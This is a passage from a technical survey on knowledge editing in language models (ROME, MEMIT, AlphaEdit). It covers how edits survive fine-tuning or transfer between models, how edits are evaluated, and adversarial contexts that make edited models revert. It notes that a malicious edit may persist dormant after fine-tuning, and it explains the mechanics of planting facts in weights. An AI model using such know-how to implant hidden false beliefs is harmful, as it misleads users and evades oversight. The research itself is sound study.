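| As ROME does | 0.56 | 1.04 |
| As AlphaEdit does, using only the second direction | 0.40 | 1.20 |

The AlphaEdit row assumes that ordinary text never uses the second direction. Its values are fractions of the correction AlphaEdit makes for the stored key. Which row would show the largest loss in practice depends on how fine-tuning moves real keys, which has to be measured.

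An editor who has saved the row vector can measure *a* by running the fine-tuned model once on the subject. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) made a similar measurement for MEMIT edits. It found that adding a learned prefix to the prompt, without changing any weights, shrank the update's contribution while the old answer regained support in later layers.

### Changes at and above the edited layer

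Training can also change the edited matrix itself. If it adds a matrix *D*, the layer's output for the subject becomes

$$Wk' + Dk' + a\,(v_* - Wk_*).$$

The middle term may cancel part of the correction, add to it, or point in another direction. Training data that don't concern the subject favour none of these outcomes.

The later layers then turn the result into an answer. Let *b* be, roughly, the share of the correction's old effect on the scores that remains after those layers change. In the invented example from the first section, the rest of the network puts "Seattle" 5 points ahead and the edit adds 8 points to "Paris". The edit now adds 8*ab* points, so "Paris" wins only if *ab* is above 0.625. With *a* at 0.56 and no change in the later layers, "Seattle" leads by 0.52. If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, "Paris" still leads, but only by 0.12, so a slightly larger change in the weights could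 make the edit fail.

MEMIT has a further problem because Meng and colleagues fit each layer's update to keys that the updates in earlier layers have already changed. If fine-tuning later weakens the update at layer 3, the keys at layers 4 to 8 no longer match the ones MEMIT used, even if the weights in those layers stay the same. *FisherEdit* (2026) uses this dependence between layers to explain why its measurements in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct were noisier at the last edited layer than at the first. Later edits also change the weights. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues report that MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail after 2,000 sequential edits, although a single batch of 10,000 works.

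### How many edits survive fine-tuning

In the largest test so far, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) compared 254 configurations of model, dataset, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They edited the models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, but not ROME. MEND uses a separately trained network to turn gradients into edits. After editing, they fine-tuned the models on commonsense reasoning questions and, in a smaller set of runs, on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts.

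They used three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that it adds to some of them. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately.

The table gives the success rate on zsRE, in percent, after 1,000 edits.

| Editor and model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA | Full fine-tuning |
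|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.10 | 84.53 | 85.31 | 98.74 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.85 | 43.51 | 45.18 | 81.22 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 | 51.38 | 46.52 | 46.00 | 10.22 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.31 | 84.74 | 81.70 | 98.98 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 93.13 | 54.52 | 55.11 | 24.74 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |

The success rate of AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after LoRA fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues single this out as the largest drop, though full fine-tuning of the same edited model lowered the rate more, to 24.36%. Full fine-tuning hardly affected MEMIT edits in GPT-J at this scale, and in GPT-2 XL their success rate rose by more than three points.

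These differences make the overall averages misleading. Across the zsRE runs, full fine-tuning cut success by an average of 38.10%, more than LoRA or DoRA did. But that average combines a cut of 74.41% in Llama 2 with one of only 4.51% in GPT-J, where LoRA and DoRA were more harmful.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J resists better because its MLP matrices are larger. This is hard to judge from three models that differ in many other ways. Fine-tuning may also have changed GPT-J less. Their measurements of internal activations fit this explanation, since the gap between fine-tuned models and models that were not fine-tuned was clearest in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2.

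Edits survived fine-tuning less often when more of them had been made. For MEMIT in GPT-J, LoRA fine-tuning lowered edit success by about 10 points with 100 edits, 15 with 1,000 and 30 with 10,000. In five of six comparisons, fewer edits survived training on HotpotQA than on the commonsense questions, and the largest gap was 14.31 points. HotpotQA contains far more factual material, so training on it may change the model's representations of names more.

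### Why AlphaEdit may lose more

AlphaEdit usually lost more of its edits than MEMIT did. Cheng and colleagues argue that this is because AlphaEdit stores its corrections in little-used directions, which fine-tuning can fill with new information without increasing the training loss.

An unused direction in the edited matrix isn't necessarily easy for fine-tuning to overwrite. The gradient for a down-projection is a sum of products, each combining an error signal with the key of one training token. In directions where these keys have almost no component, the gradient is almost zero, and plain gradient descent leaves the matrix nearly unchanged. Some overwriting is still possible, because commonly used optimisers rescale each weight's gradient, which can spread changes into other directions, and the fine-tuning text may use directions that the Wikipedia facts did not.

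Another possible explanation is that the subject's key changes. AlphaEdit's row vector responds only to the part of the key that lies in these rarely used directions. That part may be small, so a small shift in the key could remove much of it. Measuring *a* for both editors in the same fine-tuned model would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Problems in the published tables

Several numbers in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* conflict with one another, and this affects what can safely be quoted.

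- For Llama 2 with 1,000 MEMIT edits, the four CounterFact scores are identical to the four zsRE scores. The CounterFact row is probably the wrong one, because its 51.38% before fine-tuning falls between 100% for 100 edits and 86.96% for 10,000.
- The text reports average losses of 28.71% for LoRA and 29.88% for DoRA, and concludes that DoRA removes slightly more edits. The averages match a summary table whose LoRA and DoRA columns appear to be swapped relative to the raw scores. With the columns corrected, LoRA removes slightly more, though a gap of one or two points means little in either direction.
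- The edit flip ratio doesn't agree with the success rates.

Cheng and colleagues introduced the flip ratio for a good reason. A stable success rate can hide many individual failures if other edits start to work at the same time, so they count the failures separately:

$$\text{edit flip ratio} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it}}{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning}}.$$

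The headline ratio is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J after LoRA. But the success rate in that run fell from 89.81% to 49.97%, so at least 44% of the working edits must have failed, and by this definition the ratio can't be lower than that. With DoRA, the success rate of the same edits fell by 66.17 percentage points, yet the reported ratio is 0.

The zsRE scores may give partial credit for multi-token answers, since 100 edits produced scores such as 99.07%, which isn't a whole number of edits. That could explain part of the mismatch, but not a case on CounterFact in which all 1,000 MEMIT edits worked in GPT-J before DoRA and 99% worked afterwards. The ratio there should be 1%, but the table gives 6.82%. Until someone recalculates the ratios from the released data, the success rates are safer to use.

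### Training only some of the layers

Cheng and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning damages edits only by overwriting the edited matrices. If so, training the other layers should leave the edits intact. They used AlphaEdit edits of CounterFact facts in Llama 2.

| Layers trained | Success, 100 edits | Success, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.00 | 100.00 |
| Edited layers only | 66.00 | 57.80 |
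| Unedited layers only | 72.00 | 60.30 |
| All layers, as given in this comparison | 98.00 | 90.55 |
| All layers, LoRA, from the main results | 66.00 | 52.40 |
| All layers, DoRA, from the main results | 61.00 | 56.90 |

Training only the unedited layers broke between a quarter and two-fifths of the edits. The edited matrices didn't change in those runs, so the damage must have come from altered keys, altered later layers, or both.

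Cheng and colleagues also conclude that training selected layers removes more edits than training all of them, and that concentrated updates are more disruptive. They base this on the fourth row of the table, which looks like a copying error because its two scores exactly match those of GPT-2 XL after DoRA in the main results. The Llama 2 scores in the main results are much lower, and compared with those, training selected layers removed about as many edits as training all layers, or fewer.

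Someone who wants to remove an edit therefore has little reason to train only the edited layers. Doing so also made the training less effective. With 100 edits, average accuracy on the commonsense tasks was 65.43% after training the edited layers and 80.61% after training the other layers.

Activation measurements showed that fine-tuning moved the internal vectors much further than editing did, and in a nearly perpendicular direction. Cheng and colleagues attribute the loss of edits to this shift. However, a perpendicular shift leaves the component along the correction's direction unchanged, so it doesn't cancel the correction. It could still weaken the edit indirectly, because each layer normalises the running vector before using it. If a vector of length 3 gains a perpendicular component of length 4, its length becomes 5, and after normalisation the original part is three-fifths as large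 as it would have been without the shift.

They also found that edits that survived had initially produced larger activation changes than edits that failed. The comparison used only 20 prompts of each kind, but the result is what we would expect if an edit fails once its remaining effect is weaker than the support for other answers.

### Edited facts and facts learned in pretraining

Fine-tuning can damage any fact, so measuring how it affects edits requires a comparison with unedited facts. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, make this comparison for editing methods including ROME. They chose 50 CounterFact facts to edit and 100 others to leave alone. The model originally answered all 150 correctly and by a clear margin. They made each ROME edit in a fresh copy of the model, then fine-tuned that copy. They removed training texts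 that shared content words with the facts under test, so that the training would not teach or contradict those facts.

An answer counted as retained if the model's first word, ignoring words such as "the", was correct. Llama3-8B retained the following shares of answers after instruction tuning.

| Editing method | Edited facts | Unedited facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.374 | 0.824 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.634 | 0.831 |
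| MALMEN | 0.815 | 0.817 |

MALMEN, like MEND, uses a trained network to compute its edits. With 50 edited facts, a single run could give only multiples of 0.02, so the figures are presumably averages over several runs.

Wen and Zhang tried four kinds of training on GPT-2 XL: ordinary web text, factual statements in the style of CounterFact, sentiment classification, and instruction tuning. About 80% of the unedited facts survived each kind. ROME and MEMIT edits survived least often, except after training on factual statements, when ROME edits survived more often than those made by any other method. Wen and Zhang suggest that training on a similar format helps preserve ROME's edits. The amount of training may also have affected the results, since each task had its own stopping rule and the factual dataset had only 3,000 examples.

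Editing alone, before any fine-tuning, had already reduced the share of unedited facts answered correctly from 100% to about 80%. That is a surprisingly large side effect for a single ROME edit, and it complicates the comparison because the facts most easily disturbed may have been lost before fine-tuning began. But Wen and Zhang also fine-tuned models they hadn't edited, and a similar share of the known facts survived in those. The gap between 37% and 82% is therefore too large to be explained by the earlier losses.

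The model's confidence did not predict this. Immediately after a ROME edit, the new object had a probability above 99%, while the correct answers to unedited questions averaged around 60%, yet the unedited answers lasted longer. Wen and Zhang's explanation is that pretraining spreads a fact over many layers and many ways of expressing it, whereas ROME puts it in one place. This fits Hochman and colleagues' finding of alternative paths in unedited models, since a fact that several sets of layers can produce doesn't depend on a single key.

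MALMEN's results show that not all edits are fragile, but they don't isolate the cause. MALMEN changed the last six layers in both models while ROME changed layer 6, and the two methods also compute their updates in unrelated ways.

### What freezing layers protects

Wen and Zhang next looked for a way to make edits survive later fine-tuning. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, using either ROME or single-layer fine-tuning, and then trained only the layers above layer 10, 20, 30 or 40 of the model's 48. Edits survived better as this cutoff rose. When they trained only the layers above 40, edited facts survived as well as unedited ones.

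The experiment separates two of the causes. With everything up to layer 10 frozen, the subject's key at layer 1 and the edited matrix stay the same, so *a* equals 1. Any remaining loss must come from later layers responding differently to the same value. Such losses did occur, since raising the threshold improved the results further.

In a second experiment, they edited layer 10 and trained only five neighbouring layers at a time. Training damaged the edits most when the five layers were centred on layer 10, and less when they were elsewhere. The model retained unedited facts about equally well wherever the trained layers were.

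This is consistent with the damage Cheng and colleagues saw from training unedited layers, because in their experiment all the layers outside the edited range could change together, including those that produce the keys. Five layers some distance from the edit have much less influence.

The simplest way to protect an edit during fine-tuning is to freeze every layer up to and including the last edited one. This keeps the keys and the edited matrices fixed, though later layers can still change. Freezing also slows training, because the remaining layers need more passes over the data to learn as much, and it becomes impractical if the edits occupy many layers. Editing after fine-tuning avoids the problem, at least until the next round of training.

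Cheng and colleagues propose two less restrictive safeguards, which they haven't tested. One penalises changes to activations in the edited layers during training, and the other keeps the training updates out of the directions that the edits use. The formula for *a* suggests a narrower penalty for ROME. Only the part of the key's shift that lies along $C^{-1}k_*$ affects how much of the correction the layer writes:

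$$a - 1 = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}(k' - k_*)}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Training could keep this one number near zero for each edit while leaving the rest of the key free to change. That would protect the edit only at the edited layer, and nobody seems to have tried it.

### Losing the new answer and regaining the old one

zsRE checks only whether the model's top answer is the new object, so a failure doesn't show which answer replaced it. A failure on CounterFact shows that the old object is now more likely than the new one, but a third answer may be more likely than both.

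When Wen and Zhang trained ROME-edited copies of GPT-2 XL on web text, the word that replaced the new object was usually a related one and seldom the old object. One of the edits changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft (the old object) to Apple (the new object).

| Stage | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 0.258, Nokia 0.201 |
| After the edit | Apple 0.992, Nokia 0.004 |
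| After 0.4 epochs of fine-tuning | Apple 0.297, Intel 0.179 |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 0.247, Nokia 0.147 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. "Microsoft" never returned to the top three, and "Intel" ranked first even after Wen and Zhang removed every training text containing "window", "mobile" or "develop".

The old object didn't return as the leading answer on one kind of prompt. Suppression would also produce that result, so it doesn't support their conclusion that ROME is good at erasing the old fact. What remains of the correction may still favour technology companies in general over Microsoft, in which case the edit has become too weak to produce "Apple" but is still strong enough to suppress "Microsoft".

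Cheng and colleagues' examples are more varied. One edit had changed the country of the television series *Savdhaan India* to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered "India" again. Another had changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". A few edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these had conflicted with other edits in the same batch, and that fine-tuning weakened those other edits.

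Their CounterFact scores also give a rough measure of how far the old preference returns. Before editing, Llama 2 preferred the new object on 20% of a sample of 100 facts, so the score should drop to about that level if fine-tuning completely restores the old preferences. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, it fell from 99.10% to 52.40% after LoRA. The model still preferred the new object for about half the facts, so for many facts the old preference had not returned.

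In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits scored 21.92% on CounterFact and 24.74% on zsRE after full fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues had measured 22.2% on both datasets before any editing. Judged by these scores, the edits were gone and the old preferences had returned. But the same training barely changed MEMIT's CounterFact score, which went from 93.40% to 92.60%. AlphaEdit may be that much more sensitive to fine-tuning, or the run may have started by mistake from an unedited model, which would give similar scores, so the experiment needs repeating.

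A clearer experiment would count new, old and other answers separately and also fine-tune an unedited copy of the model on the same data. If that copy answers only 80% of the original questions correctly, as in the experiments by Wen and Zhang, an edited model can't be expected to return to the old object much more often than that.

An edit that has stopped working may still be in the weights. If training did not change the edited matrix, the whole update is still there, and only the key or the later layers have changed. Another round of training, or an unusual prompt, could bring the key closer to $k_*$ and make the edit effective again. Fine-tuning meant to remove a malicious edit may therefore only suppress it, much as the edit suppressed the original fact.

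### Copying an edit into a fine-tuned sibling

Suppose a developer has edited a base model and wants the same correction in a version that someone fine-tuned earlier from the unedited base. The quickest approach would be to add the saved update to the corresponding matrix. Write $\tilde W$ for that matrix in the fine-tuned model and $\tilde k$ for the key that "Space Needle" produces there. After copying, the layer returns

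$$\tilde W\tilde k + a\,(v_* - Wk_*),$$

where *a* is the same fraction as before, calculated with $\tilde k$. For this to equal $v_*$, it is not enough that *a* equals 1. The fine-tuned layer must also have the same output for the subject as the original layer had, because the correction is a difference from that original output. Even then, the later layers have to respond to $v_*$ as they did in the base model.

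No published experiment appears to have copied a factual edit between language models and measured the result, so this is a prediction based on indirect evidence from the fine-tuning studies. If the training data are unrelated to the edited fact, training should change the weights in roughly the same way whether or not the edit is present. Editing first and then fine-tuning would therefore give nearly the same model as fine-tuning first and then copying the edit in. If so, a ROME edit copied into an instruction-tuned Llama3-8B would work about as often as the edits that Wen and Zhang fine-tuned, a little over a third of the time. It should work more often in a model that was fine-tuned more lightly.

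Evidence from other kinds of weight change is mixed. Complete fine-tuning updates often transfer well between versions of a model, as in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. But *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) describes adapters (small trained additions, such as LoRA's) that fail when moved to an updated base model. It attributes the failure to changes in how the base model stores knowledge within and between its feed-forward layers.

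The nearest direct test comes from image recognition. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that edit a trained network's weights, for example to help it recognise noisy images. They then either copied the resulting weight changes into other networks or ran the program again on each one. Among networks that shared a pretrained starting point, copying kept 96% and 87% of the gain from rerunning the program, for the two kinds of image corruption they tested. This shows that copying edits between such networks can work, but the figures are weak evidence of how often a copied fact would survive, because these edits correct for a property of the whole image and don't depend on a single key.

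### Copying between separately trained models

The results were very different for networks trained separately. Li and colleagues used small vision transformers that differed only in their random training seed. Copying the changes made by ten programs changed performance by between −1.42 and +0.01 points on average, while rerunning the programs on each network kept 83% to 110% of the original gain.

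An edit copied between two models with the same design may not work, because their neurons can be in different orders. Reordering the neurons in an MLP layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the layer computes. With a permutation matrix Π, which only reorders entries, the two matrices become $\Pi W_{up}$ and $W_{down}\Pi^{\top}$, and every key *k* becomes Π*k*. A copied row vector still has the old order, so it generally won't match the reordered keys.

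In the two-dimensional example, swapping the two neurons leaves the subject's key $(1, 1)$ unchanged, so a copied update still makes the full correction. But the common key $(1, 0)$ becomes $(0, 1)$, and the update now shifts its output by 1.6 instead of 0.4. The edit would still pass a test on its own prompt, despite doing more damage to ordinary text. In a layer with thousands of neurons, reordering them would almost certainly change the subject's key too, so it would no longer match the update.

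The output side has the same problem, because the column vector Λ specifies the change to each entry of the residual stream, and separately trained models use those entries differently. A vector that leads to "Paris" in one model has no particular meaning in the other.

If two models differed only in the order of their neurons, reordering the update in the same way would repair it exactly. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, use this idea to transfer complete fine-tuning updates to newly pretrained models, and report success on image and text tasks. But separately trained models differ by more than the order of their neurons. When Li and colleagues matched the neurons by their activations before copying, the two changes they tried shifted performance by −0.01 and +4.17 points, whereas running the programs again improved it by about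 29 and 16 points.

An update usually can't be copied between different architectures because their weight matrices differ in size. The down-projection maps 6,400 numbers to 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 to 4,096 in GPT-J. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have down-projections of the same size, but copying an update between them still wouldn't work, because its entries refer to neurons and residual-stream directions of the original model and are arbitrary numbers in any other.

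### Recomputing the update

The request to place the Space Needle in Paris and the procedure for making the edit can be reused in a new model. But the editor has to collect the subject's key again, search for a value using the new model's later layers, and use a matrix *C* built from that model's keys. If the architecture is different, the editor also has to choose a new layer.

To check quickly whether an edit is worth copying to a fine-tuned sibling, the editor runs the sibling on the subject, calculates *a* from the saved row vector, and compares the layer's output with $Wk_*$ from the base model. If *a* is close to 1 and the outputs nearly agree, the copied edit may work, and the editor can use a few prompts to test whether the later layers still turn the edited output into "Paris". Otherwise, recomputing the edit is better.

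*One for All* (2025) avoids both copying and recomputing. It fine-tunes one small model on the new facts, runs it alongside each large model, and combines their predictions. It uses a special token to estimate whether a question concerns an edited fact, and so how much weight to give the small model. With 1,000 zsRE facts and three large models, this scored 0.92 on average, compared with 0.78 for MEMIT, which had to edit each model separately. The large models keep their original weights, so the old fact remains in all of them and returns whenever one is run without the small model.

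## Checking an edit by the model's answers

After changing a model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris, an editor can check the edit by asking the model questions. The quickest check takes one pass through the model per prompt. The checks that take the most work need a specially written context for every fact or a full set of benchmark tasks. Edits often pass the quick checks but fail the ones that take more work.

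### What the standard scores let through

The efficacy score on CounterFact measures only whether the edited model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. Suppose it gives the new object, "Paris", a probability of 0.30 and the old one, "Seattle", 0.25. The edit counts as a success, but an application that samples answers according to their probabilities will get "Seattle" one time in four. An application that always takes the top answer may get "Paris", but a change of wording could reverse such a small lead. An edit with "Paris" at 0.02 and "Seattle" at 0.01 also passes, although the model will nearly always answer something else.

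The new object's lead over the old one is rarely narrow on the edited prompt itself. But in Meng and colleagues' tests, its average lead was much smaller on rewordings of the prompt, so there could be many narrow leads among them.

The old object can also stay near the top of the list even when the new object is much more probable. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, edited GPT-J with ROME and found the old answer among the ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases. A high rank doesn't always mean a high probability. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.98, the other nine tokens share at most 0.02. "Seattle" might also make the top ten because it is a well-known city. To find out how much of the 46% reflects the old fact, one could count how often a comparable city that was never the right answer makes the top ten.

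Recording the probabilities of the new and old objects, along with the model's top answer, gives more information than the efficacy score alone. When the objects are single tokens, all three come from the forward pass used to compute that score.

### Letting the model write its own answer

When an answer is several tokens long, many evaluations use a shortcut called teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once. The model predicts each answer token from the correct tokens before it. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model would have begun with another first name, it is still given "Horacio" and can get credit for "Coppola".

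Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this and other shortcuts raise editing scores in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit from 19,249 questions in three ordinary question-answering datasets, then edited each model to correct the answers it had got wrong. Six editing methods scored about 96% under the usual tests, but averaged 38.5% in Llama-2-7b-chat under realistic ones.

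That average understates ROME's performance because it includes two methods that add a separate memory to the model, GRACE and WISE, which scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The other four averaged 52.0%. The corrected version of ROME fell from 0.955 to 0.585 in this model and from 0.987 to 0.691 in Llama-3-8b. On CounterFact edits in Llama-3-8b, it fell only from 0.999 to 0.877.

In a separate experiment on 3,000 questions, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time. Each row of their results for ROME in Llama-3-8b keeps the changes from the rows above it.

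| Change to the test | ROME's score |
|---|---|
| Bare question, correct tokens supplied, score by share of tokens matched | 0.985 |
| Put task instructions before the question | 0.930 |
| Let the model generate its own tokens | 0.851 |
| Have another language model judge the whole answer | 0.783 |
| Stop at a natural end, not at the length of the correct answer | 0.556 |

The last score is well below the 0.691 for the same model and editor in the full comparison, so the size of each step is uncertain, but the stopping rule clearly matters most. Without it, edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One correctly answered "April 1st", then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Another kept repeating Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name. The final drop therefore mixes false statements with repetition, which is a fault in the writing rather than the fact. Someone checking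 an edit should read a sample of the failures to see which kind they are.

Longer texts can reveal further problems. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) rated paragraphs written by edited models and found more factual drift after ROME and MEMIT edits than after MEND edits. Its ratings were barely related to the usual scores. A typical failure was a paragraph that contradicted itself.

### Reversed questions and implied facts

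All the questions so far contain the words "Space Needle", which produce the key that triggers the edit. A prompt such as "The most famous tower in Seattle is the" doesn't produce that key, so the model may well continue with "Space Needle" as it did before the edit. In an early investigation of ROME cited by He et al., edits often failed to work in both directions or to carry over to synonyms.

ROME is meant to change a fact in only one direction, so a reversed question that still gets the old answer doesn't show that the edit failed. The correct new answer is also sometimes unclear. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris doesn't specify which tower is now the most famous in Seattle.

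Some other facts do follow from an edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these ripple effects and test them with the RippleEdits benchmark. In one of their examples, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows GPT-2 XL's accuracy, in percent, on four of their six tests after each kind of edit.

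| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Facts about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| The edited fact, reached through another subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
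| The subject's other properties | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The other two tests check that the model retains the subject's existing siblings and that the edit carries over to the subject's other names, such as Prince Roger Nelson. Accuracy on other names was at least 86.8% in every setting, which is consistent with how ROME works if those names produce similar keys.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model had the necessary facts beforehand, so failed edits and missing knowledge can't explain these scores. The last row is worrying because it covers properties that should not change, and after a successful ROME edit the model answered only about 38% of these questions correctly. The neighbourhood score misses this damage because it covers only questions about other subjects.

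The models tested are old, and accuracy rose with size. But stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked much better than editing in the same models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average, so the model could draw many of these conclusions when the fact was in its context.

The old answer returns in a minority of failures on implied facts. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 such failures for each model. After ROME edits in LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%.

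An edited model may give its original answer without using the fact that was edited. For example, if it outputs that the Space Needle is in the United States, it may have inferred the country from Seattle or learned it as a separate fact. Asking for the city in the same context helps distinguish the two.

### Questions that need two steps

To infer some implied facts, the model must combine two facts without writing out the first. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", it has to identify the Burj Khalifa and then recall its country. *MQuAKE* (2023) is a benchmark of such chains. In its tests on GPT-J, accuracy was much lower on chains of three or four facts than on chains of two, and it fell as more facts in the chain changed.

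He et al. used MQuAKE to test how the edited layer affects two-step questions, such as which country the tallest building is in. In 240 cases they edited the first fact, for example making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so that the right answer became France. In 359 cases they edited the second, for example moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain. Worked examples in the prompt encouraged GPT-J to answer directly. The table gives accuracy on reworded direct questions and on two-step questions. The last column gives the neighbourhood score from a separate test on 100 CounterFact records.

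| Edited layers | First fact: direct | First fact: two-step | Second fact: direct | Second fact: two-step | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 96.7 | 27.9 | 88.5 | 12.5 | 50.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

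When an edit changes a single layer, the best layer to edit depends on the fact being changed. He and colleagues explain this by the order of the computation. The question never names the Burj Khalifa, so the model has to work out which building it means before it can use a fact about it. By then the computation has passed layer 5, so an edit stored there comes too early to help. Biran and colleagues (2024), whom He and colleagues cite, call this problem "hopping too late".

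Editing a later layer also has a drawback, which shows in the two columns for direct questions. The update matches a reworded prompt less well, because the subject's key changes more with the wording. He and colleagues compared the subject's key in the original prompt with its key in a reworded one. The average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, presumably because deeper keys contain more information from the surrounding words.

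Dividing two-step accuracy by direct accuracy roughly removes this effect. The ratio falls from 31% at layer 5 to 10% at layer 20 for edits to the first fact, and rises from 5% to 36% for edits to the second. This supports the explanation by depth, but even at the better layer, the model failed the two-step question for about two-thirds of the facts it could give directly.

Other work suggests that order is only part of the problem. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) analysed 100 two-step questions in GPT-2 Large and found that MLPs in layers 17 to 22 also contribute, much later than the early layers that standard edits change. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined chains of facts that models got wrong even though they could state each fact separately. It found that the models had not recalled enough about the later facts in their early layers, so recall of those facts does not happen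 only in deeper layers.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a more specific explanation in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using fine-tuning instead of ROME. The models recalled 97–100% of the new facts. They answered two-step questions correctly 81–89% of the time when the new object was the final answer, but only about 30% of the time when it was an intermediate step. For two-step questions built from their original knowledge, the figure was 51–54%.

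Shi then replaced the internal vector for the intermediate entity with the one the unedited model produces for the new object's name in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from at most 0.28 to about 0.54. The second step evidently still worked, but fine-tuning had taught the model to output the new object without making the internal vector for the phrase that refers to it resemble the object's own. Adding a training term to correct this raised accuracy to between 0.62 and 0.71 in the three models. Nobody has yet added such a term to ROME's search for a value.

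### Writing the fact at several layers

He et al. propose a different remedy, called redundant editing. They run ROME separately at several layers of the original model and put all the edited matrices into one copy of the model. With six layers, average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%.

All of the gain came from edits to the second fact, where accuracy rose from 3.9% to 39.8%. Accuracy after edits to the first fact fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. The neighbourhood score also dropped to 17.0, so for 83% of prompts about neighbouring subjects the model now gave the new object a higher probability than the correct one. A fluency score based on the variety of word sequences fell from 620.9 to 289.8, which indicates very repetitive text.

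The way the method combines edits may explain much of this. ROME computes each update as if it were the only one, so making six updates can apply the full correction six times. MEMIT avoids this by giving each layer only part of the correction.

The damage also gives a reason to doubt the gain. Redundant editing helped only when the edit changed the second fact, which is the easier kind of question in Shi's distinction. The right answer is then the new object itself, so a model that produces "Spain" far too readily will answer more of these questions correctly without combining the two facts. The method did not help with the harder kind, where the edit changes the first fact and the new object is only an intermediate step towards the answer.

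He and colleagues found direct evidence of the same tendency. After first-fact edits, GPT-J sometimes answered with the stepping stone, such as "Eiffel Tower" when the question asked for a country. They removed that answer from consideration and counted how many more questions the model then got right:

$$\text{overfitting} = \frac{\text{correct with it removed} - \text{correct normally}}{\text{correct with it removed}}.$$

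This rose from 3.2% in the unedited model to 29.8% after an edit at layer 5 and to 55.8% after the six-layer edit. The increase is large, although the underlying counts don't match the accuracies in the table above, probably because they come from a different sample or scoring rule.

Editing three layers is a milder option that raised the average to 20.2%, but the neighbourhood score still fell to 50.8. An application that lets the model write out its steps may not need the remedy, since each step then resembles a direct question. Anyone repeating these tests with many edits in one model should also check the reference answers, because *DeepEdit* (2024) found that edits from other questions make 998 of them wrong in a commonly used 3,000-question subset of MQuAKE.

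### Contexts that bring the old answer back

The checks above use ordinary questions. A more demanding one adds text designed to make the model revert. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new object on the plain prompt but the old one when such text precedes it. They used three kinds of text, which in the Space Needle example would be:

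- a summary of up to three sentences from the Wikipedia article on Seattle
- the word "Seattle" repeated several times
- the question "Is the Space Needle in Seattle?"

They tested three models on facts that each model answered correctly before editing. The table shows how often, in percent, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer on their CounterFact cases. PMET is another method that edits MLP layers.

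| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 54.95 | 61.74 | 38.37 |
| r-ROME | 54.95 | 64.39 | 40.48 |
| MEMIT | 52.75 | 40.15 | 37.21 |
| PMET | 70.33 | 66.67 | 39.29 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.53 | 68.18 | 34.52 |
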